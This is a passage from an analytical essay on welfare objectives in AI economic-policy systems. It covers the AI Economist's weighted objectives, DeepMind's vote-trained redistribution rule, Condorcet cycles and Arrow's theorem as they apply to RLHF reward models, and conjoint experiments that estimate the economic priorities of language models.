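where productivity is the total number of coins, and

equality = 1 − [N/(N − 1)] × Gini coefficient

for *N* workers. Equality is 1 when all workers have the same number of coins and 0 when one worker has everything.

Suppose one tax schedule gives an equality of 0.5 and an output of 100, and another gives an equality of 0.8 and an output of 65.

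| Objective | Equality 0.5, output 100 | Equality 0.8, output 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Equality × output | 50 | **52** |
| Square root of equality × output | **71** | 58 |

Under the researchers' formula, the planner would choose the second schedule and give up 35% of output. If the formula used the square root of equality instead, the planner would choose the first. Both formulas reward equality and output, so both fit the description "a balance between equality and productivity". The planner's choice switches to the first schedule when the designer raises equality to a power below about 0.92. The researchers' formula uses a power of 1, and although this is the simplest choice, its simplicity does not justify giving up a third of an economy's output.

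The formula also contains welfare weights that are hard to see. With four workers, it is equivalent to a weighted sum in which a coin counts 2 for the poorest worker, 1.33 for the next, 0.67 for the third and 0 for the richest. If only the richest worker gains a coin, output rises by one, but equality falls just enough to cancel the gain. Her own consumption therefore adds nothing to the planner's objective, though her work still contributes through the tax she pays and the wood and stone she buys from the others.

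With only two people, the score is twice the poorer one's income. Policies A, B and C from the first example of social welfare functions would score 40, 80 and 90, so the supposed compromise ranks policy C first, as the worst-off rule does.

### A utilitarian objective with unequal weights

Zheng and colleagues call their second objective utilitarian. It adds up the workers' utilities, but it first multiplies each by a weight:

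score = ω₁u₁ + ω₂u₂ + … + ωₙuₙ, with ωᵢ proportional to 1/incomeᵢ

The weights add up to 1. If one worker earns 100 coins and another earns 20, the richer worker has a weight of 1/6 and the poorer one has a weight of 5/6.

An extra coin adds about 1.45 times as much utility when it goes to the poorer worker, so even an unweighted utilitarian sum favours her a little. The weights multiply this ratio by five, to about 7.2. In the leaky-bucket thought experiment, if the recipient has half the donor's income, a transfer raises the unweighted sum as long as less than about 15 cents of each dollar leaks away. With the weights, the limit is about 57 cents.

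The researchers give the formula and explain that its weights emphasize workers with low incomes. Economists sometimes call any weighted sum of utilities "utilitarian". But a minister who read only that the system had raised "utilitarian social welfare" would probably think that everyone's well-being counted equally.

The definition of the weights is also inconsistent. The main text bases them on income before tax, while the formula in the methods section uses the coins a worker holds, which taxes and payments change. Under the formula, a worker who receives a payment would count for less afterwards. Under either definition, the weight doesn't depend on why a worker earns little, so a skilled builder who prefers to rest gains weight just as an unskilled gatherer does.

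### The results against Saez's formula

The main competitor was Saez's formula, which gives the best tax rate at each income as

t = (1 − G)/(1 − G + a × e)

This is the formula for inferring a top earner's welfare weight, rearranged to give the tax rate. *G* is the average weight on people above that income, and *a* and the elasticity *e* mean the same as before.

The researchers estimated the elasticity from the simulated workers' behaviour, as economists do with tax data, and got about 0.87, but Saez's formula scored best when they used about 3. With *a* at 2 and a weight of 0.5 on top earners, an elasticity of 0.87 would give a top rate of 22%, and an elasticity of 3 would give 8%. They attribute much of the gap to trade. When the tax on high incomes rises, the best builder buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the two least skilled workers earn less, although their incomes are far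 below that tax bracket. Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect what others earn.

They used the better-performing elasticity in the comparison, which was generous to the baseline. In the main layout of the world, the learned taxes beat Saez's formula by these amounts:

| Objective | Four workers | Ten workers |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted utilitarian | 8% | 2% |
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

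The larger gains should be treated with some caution because the researchers calculated the Saez taxes with inverse-income weights in both comparisons and adjusted only the elasticity to suit each objective. For equality times productivity, they therefore compared a planner trained for that objective with a formula designed for another. The utilitarian comparison is fairer, and in it the planner's advantage shrank to 2% with ten workers, possibly because a single rich builder's purchases matter less in a larger market. If so, the advantage might be smaller still in an economy of millions.

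The researchers also tested a version of the American federal income tax and an economy with no taxes. Saez's formula always beat the American schedule on the utilitarian objective, but the American schedule often won on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. For a government choosing between these two systems, the better one would therefore depend on the objective, even though the workers, their skills and the map were the same.

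With four workers, the system learned an unusual tax schedule that put the highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and low rates just below and above that range. The 2020 version had instead set a higher top rate than the other tax systems, and Zheng and colleagues reported a 16% improvement over Saez's formula on equality times productivity among simulated workers. When people recruited online played the game for real money, the learned taxes did only about as well as Saez's on equality times productivity, though they did better on the inverse-income measure.

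### Shifting income between tax years

The high-earning workers also learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others, which moved more of their income into brackets with low rates.

Suppose the rate is 10% on the first 39 coins, 50% from 39 to 160, and 10% above that. A worker who earns 150 coins in each of two years pays about 119 coins in tax. A worker who earns 290 in one year and 10 in the next has the same total income but pays only about 78. The researchers did not see this behaviour under the American schedule. Its rates rise with income, so a worker with an uneven income pays more tax than one who earns the same total evenly.

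The learned taxes still scored highest, because the planner had trained with workers who behaved this way and adjusted the rates to them. But many people would think it unfair that two workers with the same earnings pay such different amounts. Neither objective includes equal treatment, so training discouraged such differences only if they lowered the score.

### The designers' own warnings

Zheng and colleagues included a section on ethical risk, which is unusual for a technical paper on taxation. They warned that someone could manipulate a larger future version of the AI Economist to increase inequality and hide this behind the results of an AI system. They also warned that data that under-represents some communities or kinds of worker could bias the recommended taxes. Finally, they were concerned that governments might use richer data to set taxes for each individual, and thought that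 taxing people this way would need thorough public debate.

The researchers asked anyone who used the system to publish a description of its ethical issues, and said that any policy based on such simulations should rest on code that outsiders can inspect. Two external reviewers, a law dean in Singapore and an AI specialist at the World Economic Forum, raised no further concerns and judged the research safe to publish. The researchers also said that their conclusions do not apply to any real economy.

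These precautions are sensible, but they mostly concern bad intentions and bad data. An honest official with perfect data would still have to decide whether to multiply output by equality or by its square root. The ethics section does not discuss that decision, although the paper elsewhere presents the freedom to choose any objective as an advantage and lists including different societal values as future work.

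### Larger simulations

Later researchers have mostly tried to make the simulated economy more realistic. In *TaxAI*, Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced the wood and stone with a standard economic model of households that work, save and pay taxes on income, wealth and spending. They adjusted the model to real data and ran it with up to 10,000 households, which again learned to avoid tax. The simulated government can pursue economic growth, equality, social welfare or a mixture. When it pursues growth, its score is the sum of yearly growth rates, regardless of who receives the extra output.

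To keep the calculation manageable, Mi and colleagues also limited the information given to the planner in this simulation. It receives the average wealth, income and productivity of the richest 10% of households and of the poorest 50%, but no separate figures for the 40% in between, who still pay the taxes it sets. Its taxes could therefore respond poorly to changes among these middle households, even if its objective is carefully chosen.

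In *EconGym*, Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that the AI Economist's simulated world is so unrealistic that its learned policies would transfer poorly. Their platform covers more than 25 kinds of problem, including pensions, interest rates and inheritance tax, and lets users combine households, firms, banks and government bodies.

A more realistic simulation can still produce implausible results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a planner that Mi and others trained inside the TaxAI simulation. Under the planner's policy, output per person was four times as high as under Saez's formula and nineteen times as high as under the American income tax of 2022. A tax reform is very unlikely to make Americans nineteen times as productive, so these figures probably reflect something peculiar to the simulation.

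Rawat calls the original AI Economist result "suggestive rather than decisive" because the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen welfare function, and because the workers can respond only in ways the designers included. The workers cannot emigrate, hide money abroad or lobby for an exemption.

### A language model told to raise welfare

Mi, Ming and colleagues combined this kind of simulation with a language model in *Economic World Model* (November 2026). They built a simulated American economy on the EconGym platform and trained its households on survey data from 2014 to 2018. The language model, a version of DeepSeek, proposed several policies, received the simulated results of each and then chose one. The researchers compared these choices with those it made without the simulation.

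| Objective | Policy chosen with the simulation | Change in the objective | Hours worked | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | Lower and less progressive income tax | +8.9% | +13.3% | +8.9% |
| Social welfare | Higher and more progressive income tax | +34.4% | −12.4% | −11.1% |
| Pension fund | Contributions of 17.5% instead of 9.4% | +87.1% | −3.4% | −2.5% |

The first two rows use the same language model, simulated households and tax instruments. The instruction alone determined whether the model raised or lowered taxes. Mi and colleagues accurately describe the decisions as better aligned with the specified objectives, but this alignment does not help a government choose between a policy that raises GDP by 9% and one that cuts it by 11%.

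The welfare figure is difficult to interpret because the paper never gives a formula for aggregate welfare. It does define the lifetime utility of one household, which adds up, over the years,

c^(1−σ)/(1−σ) − h^(1+γ)/(1+γ)

with later years discounted. Here *c* is consumption and *h* is hours worked, while σ and γ set how quickly extra consumption loses value and extra work becomes unpleasant. The paper does not explain how it combines the households. The likeliest answer is an unweighted sum, which is how TaxAI, by the same lead author, defines social welfare. The result is also a single total, so it does not show which households gained.

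On this definition, part of the conflict between welfare and GDP comes from leisure. When people work 12% fewer hours, GDP falls because they produce less, but leaving aside the lost income, their utility rises because they are less tired.

The percentage also has little meaning. Suppose total utility rises from 10 to 13.4, a gain of 34%. Adding 90 to the scale would change nobody's choices or preferences, but the same improvement would then be from 100 to 103.4, a gain of about 3%. Neurath's objection that pleasure has no agreed zero point applies here too. We therefore can't conclude that welfare rose three times as much as GDP fell.

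The simulation is least accurate about how much people work, which is the behaviour that matters most here. Its predicted distribution of household consumption overlapped with the real one by 94.9%, but the overlap for hours worked was only 78%. When it predicted how individual households would change their hours, its typical error was 94% of the normal spread in those changes, so it did little better than guessing the average change every time. About 24% of households in the survey reported no work, compared with 7% in the simulation, and these households are among those that a more progressive tax would be expected to help. The researchers measured the gains in the same simulation that the language model had consulted, so any error in the simulation would affect both the model's choice and the score for that choice.

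### Whether an explicit objective can be inspected

Supporters of these systems can fairly answer complaints about hidden values by pointing out that the AI Economist's objectives are printed in the paper. Ministers rarely state their welfare weights, and economists who try to infer them from tax law cannot separate priorities from mistakes. With the AI Economist, anyone who knows some algebra can work out that the richest worker's coins get zero weight, or replace equality with its square root and see what changes. Zheng and colleagues hope that open code will let many more people debate and improve economic policy in this way.

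The argument is sound, but it depends on designers publishing the formula and describing it fairly. The label "utilitarian" would mislead many readers of the AI Economist's results, and *Economic World Model* reports a large rise in welfare without giving its formula for welfare.

Knowing the objective is also not enough to predict which taxes will follow from it. Zheng and colleagues concede that they cannot explain intuitively the schedules their planner learned, because the simulated economy is too complex. A shopkeeper who asked why her income fell into the most heavily taxed range could learn only that the schedule maximised the score in the simulation. To object, she would have to dispute the score or the assumptions of the simulated economy, such as the value of η or the effort it takes to build a house. Under an ordinary tax law, she could at least ask a politician for a reason and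 argue with it.

Designers could make inspection more useful by publishing the results of training on several objectives, as well as the formulas. Training a planner on another objective takes computing time but no new theory, and the 2021 paper did this for two objectives. Members of parliament could then compare the tax rates, the hours worked and the income of each group, and see that Saez's formula scores higher than the American schedule on one objective and often lower on the other. They would still have to choose between the objectives, unless the designers trained the planner to win votes instead.

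## A redistribution rule trained to win votes

The designers of the AI Economist wrote its objective themselves. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to avoid this by training a program to find rules that people would vote for, a method they called Democratic AI. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to the question of how people should share wealth they have created together, which divides political parties. Koster and colleagues argue that AI researchers may be biased or unlike the rest of the population, and that using votes relieves researchers of the burden of choosing an objective.

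### The investment game

In each game, four people played for real money. One received 10 coins every round. The other three each received the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins depending on the game. Each player privately chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by a factor of 1.6, and a rule then divided it among the players.

The researchers started from three standard rules. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what she put in. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund according to what fraction of the coins she had each player contributed, so someone who gives 2 coins out of 2 receives as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10.

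Suppose the rich player has 10 coins, and the other three players each have 4 and contribute them all. The table shows how many coins each player has at the end of the round, including any she kept.

| Rule | Rich player, if she gives 5 | Each poorer player | Rich player, if she gives 0 | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 11.8 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| Libertarian | 13.0 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
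| Liberal egalitarian | 8.9 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 6.4 |

The rich player does best here by contributing nothing under both egalitarian rules. Under the libertarian rule, she gains by contributing, but her contribution doesn't benefit the others.

Real players' behavior roughly matched these figures. In an experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the others had less. A popular rule would therefore have to keep the rich player contributing and still give the others enough to win their votes.

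### Training on simulated voters

Training a program by trial and error takes millions of games, far too many to play with people. Koster and colleagues therefore used data from about 4,000 earlier participants to train neural networks to imitate how people contributed. In pilot games, votes depended most on a player's payout relative to her starting coins, so the researchers based the simulated votes on that ratio.

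This voting model contains something like welfare weights. If one of two otherwise equal rules pays a player one more coin over the whole game, her chance of voting for it rises from 50% to 59% if she receives 4 coins a round, but only to 53% if she receives 10. This pattern comes from real voters, a better basis than a designer's opinion. But the supplement to the study's preprint reports a later analysis of votes in the main experiments, in which the payout in plain coins predicted votes more reliably than the ratio against two of the four rival rules. A model based on coins would have counted an extra coin equally for rich and poor.

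The program that designed the rule was another neural network. In each round it received the players' starting coins and contributions and returned four shares of the fund. The researchers trained it to win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which they chose as the rival because it had won a tournament among mixtures of the standard rules. Because the training counted votes rather than elections won, the rich player's vote kept some value even when the other three were secure. The researchers then tested the program's rule on new people, used the results to improve the simulated players, and repeated the process.

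### How people voted

In the main experiments, new groups played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, in varying order. They knew the rules only as "referee A" and "referee B". Players then voted for one of the two, and a lottery selected the rule for four more rounds played for money. Each rule's chance of selection equalled its share of the vote. A rule that lost 3–1 still had a 25% chance, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

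| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on self-interested players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The learned rule's narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how equal the players were. It won 64.5% of votes when everyone started with 10 coins, but 47.4% under the greatest inequality, which the researchers report as no reliable difference. The 47.4% combines games in which the poorer players started with 2 coins and games in which they started with 4. According to the preprint's supplement, the learned rule won only 43.5% in the 2-coin games, though chance may explain part of that result because it comes from 93 groups. The simulated voters had given the learned rule between 51% and 52% at every level of inequality, so they were a poor guide to how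 inequality would affect real votes.

The human referees were 61 people who had played the game before. They trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. They based their division of the fund less on players' contributions than the program did. They gave too little to poorer players who contributed generously, and they were reluctant to give the rich player a low payout. The comparison favoured the program in one respect, because it had trained on about five million games and the referees had practised on three full games and one short one. Koster and colleagues reply that people bring a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair divisions. They also accept that players might have preferred the human referee if they had known which referee was human.

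### What the winning rule did

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. This gave the rich player a strong reason to contribute at least 5 of her 10 coins, and it penalized free riders, who benefit from a common fund without paying into it. Koster and colleagues describe the rule as combining ideas from across the political spectrum, since it redistributes towards people who started with less and penalizes those who do not contribute.

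The rule was also fairly easy to explain, because the researchers had designed the program without memory of earlier rounds. A player who received little could find out that she had contributed too small a fraction of her coins. The AI Economist's tax rates had no such simple explanation.

### A minority that could withdraw

The researchers also trained a rule on simulated players who learned to maximise only their own earnings. When wealth was unequal, this rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. It failed with real people, as the rich player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the poorer players lost out too. When everyone started with the same amount, the two learned rules were about equally popular.

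Koster and colleagues conclude that people do not prefer a policy that serves only the less wealthy majority. But the majority also had a selfish reason to treat the rich player well, because they needed her coins. If she has 10 coins and the other three have 4 each, she holds almost half the total. When everyone contributes everything, an equal division gives each player 8.8 coins. If she withdraws because the rule pays her nothing, the others get only 6.4 each.

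The result would be different for a poor minority. Suppose three players have 10 coins each and one has 2. If everyone contributes everything, the liberal egalitarian rule gives each of them 12.8 coins. If the rule paid the poor player nothing, she would presumably stop contributing and keep her 2 coins, and the others would get 16 each. They would each gain 3.2 coins by excluding her because her contribution adds so little to the fund. The power to withdraw protects people whose contribution the majority needs. A right could protect rich and poor players alike, but the experiment didn't include one.

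The researchers acknowledge that the method could lead to a "tyranny of the majority". They consider this less of a problem in their game because they modelled the game on real income distributions, in which disadvantaged people outnumber advantaged ones. For other uses, they suggest adding protection for minorities to the program's objective, much as the law often protects them. In the preprint, they add that there are no straightforward solutions, and they neither support nor oppose adding such protection.

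To provide this kind of protection, the designers would have to choose part of the objective themselves. They might guarantee that nobody ends a round with less than she would have had by keeping her coins. This would help the rich player, but the excluded poor player would still have only her 2 coins. A guaranteed minimum of 8 coins would help her much more, but somebody would have to choose that number.

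### What the players could not vote on

The players could choose how to divide the fund, but no rule could redistribute the coins they started with or kept. Chance had made one player rich, and some might have thought it fairest to share the starting coins equally, but they could not vote for that. A government faces a similar question when it decides whether to tax only what people earn or also what they inherit.

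The researchers also decided who could vote. They recruited people in Britain and the United States through crowdsourcing websites, and only the four players in a game voted on its rules. The rules affected nobody else, whereas a country's taxes usually affect people who cannot vote on them. The researchers chose the rival rules too. The preprint reasonably presents this as a way for people to keep control of the process, but the researchers had that control, not the players.

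Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) criticise the name "Democratic AI" in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*. They describe the method as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy also requires leadership, organisations that represent different interests, and deliberation. People may change their preferences during a debate, for example when a rich player hears what it is like to start with 2 coins. The experiment had no stage for debate, and a program that only adds up votes would miss such changes.

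Koster and colleagues had already said that their results do not support "AI government". They see the method as a way to discover policies, with elected representatives deciding whether to adopt them. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) concede in a later review, *Deep mechanism design*, that training on votes offers only a limited version of democracy.

### Later experiments

Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later method, HCMD-zero, that doesn't need researchers to choose rival rules. It begins with a rule that divides the fund at random. People play two games under the same rule and vote for the one they liked better. The games differ only by chance, but the votes show which divisions people preferred, and the researchers use them to train the next version. After about seven cycles, the rule was more popular than strong rules that people had designed.

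The review also warns that people may behave strategically if they know their behaviour will train the program. A rich player could withhold her coins during the training games so that the program learns to offer her more. Her power to withdraw would then influence the rule before anyone voted on it.

In another DeepMind experiment, the researchers chose the objective themselves. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour on a common pool resource problem* (2024) describes a program that distributed a shared resource among players, who then decided how much to give back. The program was trained to maximise the players' total return. This objective did not include equality, but the program learned to redistribute, and the players made roughly equal gains. It was more generous when resources were plentiful, and it temporarily gave less to players who did not reciprocate.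 The researchers then used what they had learned to write a simpler rule that they could explain. It performed about as well and was more popular. Equality seems to have raised the total return because only players who received something could give something back. This would not hold in an economy where some people cannot contribute.

### Majorities that go in circles

Training a program to win votes has a more general limit, which appears when three people divide 100 coins by majority vote. The table shows three proposals.

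| Proposal | Anna | Ben | Carla | Beaten by | Supporters of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 40 | 0 | Q | Ben and Carla |
| Q | 0 | 60 | 40 | R | Anna and Carla |
| R | 40 | 0 | 60 | P | Anna and Ben |

Each proposal loses to one of the others, so the majority has no favourite. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century French philosopher who studied it. Each voter's preferences are consistent, and the cycle arises only when their votes are combined. An equal division does not solve the problem, because each of the three proposals would beat it by two votes to one.

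A program trained to win votes would therefore learn a different answer depending on the rival it is trained against. Trained against P, it can learn Q, and trained against Q, it can learn R. The person who sets the order of voting has similar power. If the group votes first between P and Q and then between the winner and R, R wins. If it starts with Q and R, P wins.

Koster and colleagues found no cycles in the tournament they used to choose a rival. But they had also made cycles less likely by requiring their program to treat players identically if they start with the same number of coins and contribute the same amount. Two of the poorer players could not join the rich one to form a majority and take everything from the third, as Anna and Ben do to Carla under P. This restriction protects individuals rather well, but it came from the designers, not the vote.

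### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem concerns any rule that turns individual rankings of at least three options into a collective ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and the collective ranking is always consistent. If it places A above B and B above C, it must place A above C.
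- If everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on their opinion of C.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting fails the first condition, as the three proposals show. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in a person's ranking, always produces a consistent order but fails the third condition. For example, a committee of five must choose between a tax cut and a 50-euro rise in child benefit. Three members prefer the tax cut, so it wins. Then someone adds a 45-euro rise, which all five consider slightly worse than the 50-euro one.

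| Option | Three members' ranking | Two members' ranking | Borda points (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut | First | Third | 6 |
| 50-euro rise | Second | First | **7** |
| 45-euro rise | Third | Second | 2 |

The 50-euro rise now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about it or the tax cut. A minister who wanted this result could get it just by proposing a slightly worse version of her own plan.

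One way around the theorem is to offer only two options. Majority voting is then the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. The head-to-head elections in the investment game benefit from this, but somebody must first reduce the possible policies to two. Another is to vote on questions where preferences follow a simple pattern. If the only issue is the rate of a single tax, and everyone prefers rates closer to her own ideal, the middle voter's ideal rate will beat every other rate. Dividing money among several groups has no such pattern, because any two groups can gain at the expense of a third.

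A lottery can also avoid breaking a cycle arbitrarily. If it selects P, Q and R with equal probability, Anna, Ben and Carla each get about 33 coins on average. This may be acceptable when the group repeats the decision every week, but in a single decision one of them is certain to get nothing. Adding the equal division to the list would not help if the lottery is based on majority comparisons, because the equal division loses to all three proposals and would never be selected.

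The most important way around Arrow's theorem is to use more information than rankings. The utilitarian sum, the product and the worst-off rule all compare how much different people gain or lose, so the theorem does not apply to them. Suppose each of the tax cut's three supporters would gain 1 unit more welfare from it than from the 50-euro rise, while each of the other two people would gain 5 units more from the rise. The sum favours the rise by 10 to 3. If the three supporters' gains are four times as large, the sum favours the tax cut by 12 to 10. The rankings are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the votes which figures are right. Asking people how strongly they feel would help only if they used the same scale and had no reason to exaggerate. Comparing welfare between people therefore requires a judgement that is open to political dispute.

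### Votes in the training of language models

Developers of language models also combine the preferences of people who disagree. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose which of two answers they prefer. The developers use these choices to build a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a "hidden ballot" because the training formula combines conflicting judgements without a vote.

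The usual formula for the reward model is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where *r* is an answer's score. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited data and complete freedom to set each score, this method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count does. It favours answers that do well on average against the alternatives, even if a majority prefers a different one.

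The method can therefore go wrong in the same way as the committee. If the training data contain many slightly different answers that recommend higher child benefit, the number of such answers can change the scores, even though it is not evidence of what people want. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies. To use it, the developers must decide when two answers count as similar.

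Real reward models have less freedom than the ideal one because they must score every answer with the same internal settings. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank A below B even when everyone prefers A. The model finds the best fit to all the comparisons, and one unanimous comparison may have little influence on that fit.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 60 of 100 people value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 40 value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, A wins by 60 to 40, but the average value is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures such losses by dividing the best possible average by the trained model's average, which gives about 1.9 here if the model chooses A.

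The loss may be smaller if people choose less consistently between answers they value almost equally. If the 60 people with a weak preference chose A only 62% of the time, B would win about 63% of all comparisons. Some inconsistency helps because it reveals which preferences are weak. Halpern and colleagues report that the standard method's worst possible loss grows at least in proportion to how consistently people choose, and perhaps with the square of it. Typical losses could be much smaller.

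Asking each person for a little more information could also help. With only one comparison per person, developers cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one that is evenly and bitterly divided. Two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of opinions, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. The developers could then choose to maximise the sum, the product or another welfare function.

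Cycles create a further problem because a reward model ranks answers by numerical score, and such a ranking cannot contain a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. It also shows that, if there are at least three people and their rankings are partly random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. Cycles may be rarer where people agree about what makes an answer good, though it is not clear that they do on tax policy.

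Nash learning from human feedback is a newer method that doesn't use scores. Two language models compete to produce the answer that people are more likely to prefer, and training continues until neither can improve. Halpern and colleagues report that its worst-case loss of average welfare is about as small as any method can achieve from single comparisons. When preferences form a cycle, as with P, Q and R, the trained model varies its answers. Liu and colleagues see this as a way to preserve minority preferences.

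That protection disappears once a majority has a clear favourite. Suppose 55% of people favour an answer recommending lower taxes over every alternative. Without the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model, a fully trained model would give that answer every time, and the other 45% would never receive the answer they prefer.

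## What language models favour when asked about economic policy

When a finance ministry asks a language model whether to adopt a tax reform, the answer will give more weight to some consequences than to others, even if nobody at the ministry or the developer specified those priorities. Researchers can estimate them by asking many similar questions and seeing which changes in the question alter the answer. "Priorities" here means a regular pattern in the model's answers and does not imply that the model wants anything.

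### How a model acquires priorities

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. If newspapers report a factory closure as a disaster and a rise in GDP as a figure on the business page, the model learns to write about the two events differently. It can pick up specific habits this way. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 answer a Bank of England survey as various British households. Food prices strongly affected its answers about inflation, as they do people's, although the instructions did not ask for this.

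Next, developers adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites a finding by Santurkar and others that this stage moves a model's opinions towards those of liberal people with higher incomes. This can happen even if the raters aren't thinking about politics.

Anthropic trains its Claude models to criticise and revise their own answers according to written principles, as Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) explain in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*. These principles can affect economic advice even if they don't mention the economy. For example, a model trained to avoid harm might object more to a reform that puts a thousand people out of work than to a policy that leaves everyone slightly poorer than they could have been.

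### Scoring 640 scenarios

Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, estimated these weights with a conjoint experiment, a method political scientists use on voters. The model plays a minister or central bank governor who must decide on a fiscal stimulus, an interest rate, a trade deal, a tax reform or a package of regulations. Each scenario gives one of two possible forecasts for each of seven outcomes, which makes 128 combinations per policy and 640 scenarios in all. Chupilkin put every scenario to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 100 times and asked for a score from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt).

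| Forecast | Better version | Worse version | Effect of the worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Stays near 5% | Higher | −15.9 |
| Environment | Emissions and pollution fall | They rise | −14.5 |
| Inequality | Gini coefficient falls by 2 points out of 100 | Rises by 2 points | −14.3 |
| Banks | Financial system stays stable | Bank stress becomes more likely | −12.7 |
| Public debt | Below 60% of GDP | 90% of GDP | −9.0 |
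| Inflation | Near 2% | 5% | −7.1 |
| Growth | 2 points above the baseline | 0.5 points above | −2.9 |

The effects roughly add up, so they work like welfare weights in a planner's formula. A policy that keeps unemployment low but lets inflation reach 5% scores about 9 points more than one that does the reverse. Chupilkin repeated the stimulus questions with four other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Unemployment mattered most in all five models, though its effect ranged from 12 to 42 points. Growth and inflation mattered least. He concludes that the models lean left on economic policy.

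### Whether the scores lean left

The order of the rows in the table depends on the size of the steps Chupilkin chose. Even "low" growth means that the policy speeds up the economy, so none of the policies shown to the model causes a recession. The two versions of inequality are 4 Gini points apart, which would be a very large difference after only two years.

If the scores change in proportion to the forecasts, an extra percentage point of growth raises the score by about 2 points, while an extra percentage point of inflation lowers it by about 2.4 and an extra Gini point lowers it by about 3.6. If the growth forecasts had ranged from 2 points below the baseline to 2 points above, and the Gini forecasts had differed by only 1 point, growth would have mattered more than twice as much as inequality, even with the same model and weights. This calculation isn't possible for pollution or bank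 stress, because the scenarios give only the direction of change.

The design also removes much of the reason for wanting growth. Governments value growth largely because it creates jobs and makes debt easier to repay, but each scenario states unemployment and debt separately. The 2.9 points therefore measure the value of extra output when unemployment and debt are held fixed, and a conservative economist might not give that many points either.

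Chupilkin's experiment is good evidence that these models share a consistent set of priorities, but weaker evidence of where those priorities lie on a political scale. Chupilkin did not put the scenarios to any people, so the experiment cannot show whether the models are to the left of finance ministers or voters. The models' strong response to inequality and pollution fits the "left-leaning" label better than their response to unemployment and failing banks, which a conservative minister would also dislike.

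### A mayor with twelve workers

Another experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, a group led by the Chinese technology company Tencent (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had 20 language models play the mayor of a small town who hands out paid work. The 12 workers were smaller language models, and the tasks were mathematics problems and questions that required some research. A worker received the same pay whether or not it solved the task, and the mayor could give a failed task to another worker.

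The researchers arranged the tasks into 63 sequences in which the same workers tended to do well. The mayor therefore faced a choice between giving most of the work to a few good workers and sharing it out. Each model's score was

score = (1 − Gini coefficient) × efficiency

where the Gini coefficient measures how unequally the mayor shared out the tasks, and efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost. Like the AI Economist's first objective, this multiplies equality by output. In 12 of the 20 models, the Gini coefficient was above 0.5. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a "strong default utilitarian orientation" and accept severe inequality for the sake of efficiency.

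"Utilitarian" here means preferring output to equality, which is a confusing use of the word. In this experiment a worker's welfare is the number of tasks it receives, so giving a task to a different worker leaves the utilitarian total unchanged. Because failed attempts are also paid and lead to a second assignment, the total would be highest if the mayor always started with the least able workers.

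The term "default" is also questionable, because the mayor's instructions were to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" and the model received an updated Gini coefficient after every assignment.

### Preference or poor allocation

If the models had favoured output above all, they should have produced more of it. Shi and colleagues also tested some simple rules that don't use a language model.

| Who assigns the work | Fairness (1 − Gini) | Efficiency | Score |
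|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: the worker with the fewest tasks so far | 0.96 | 39 | 36.5 |
| Rule: the workers with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest-scoring model) | 0.59 | 54 | 30.1 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (most efficient model) | 0.45 | 69 | 28.1 |
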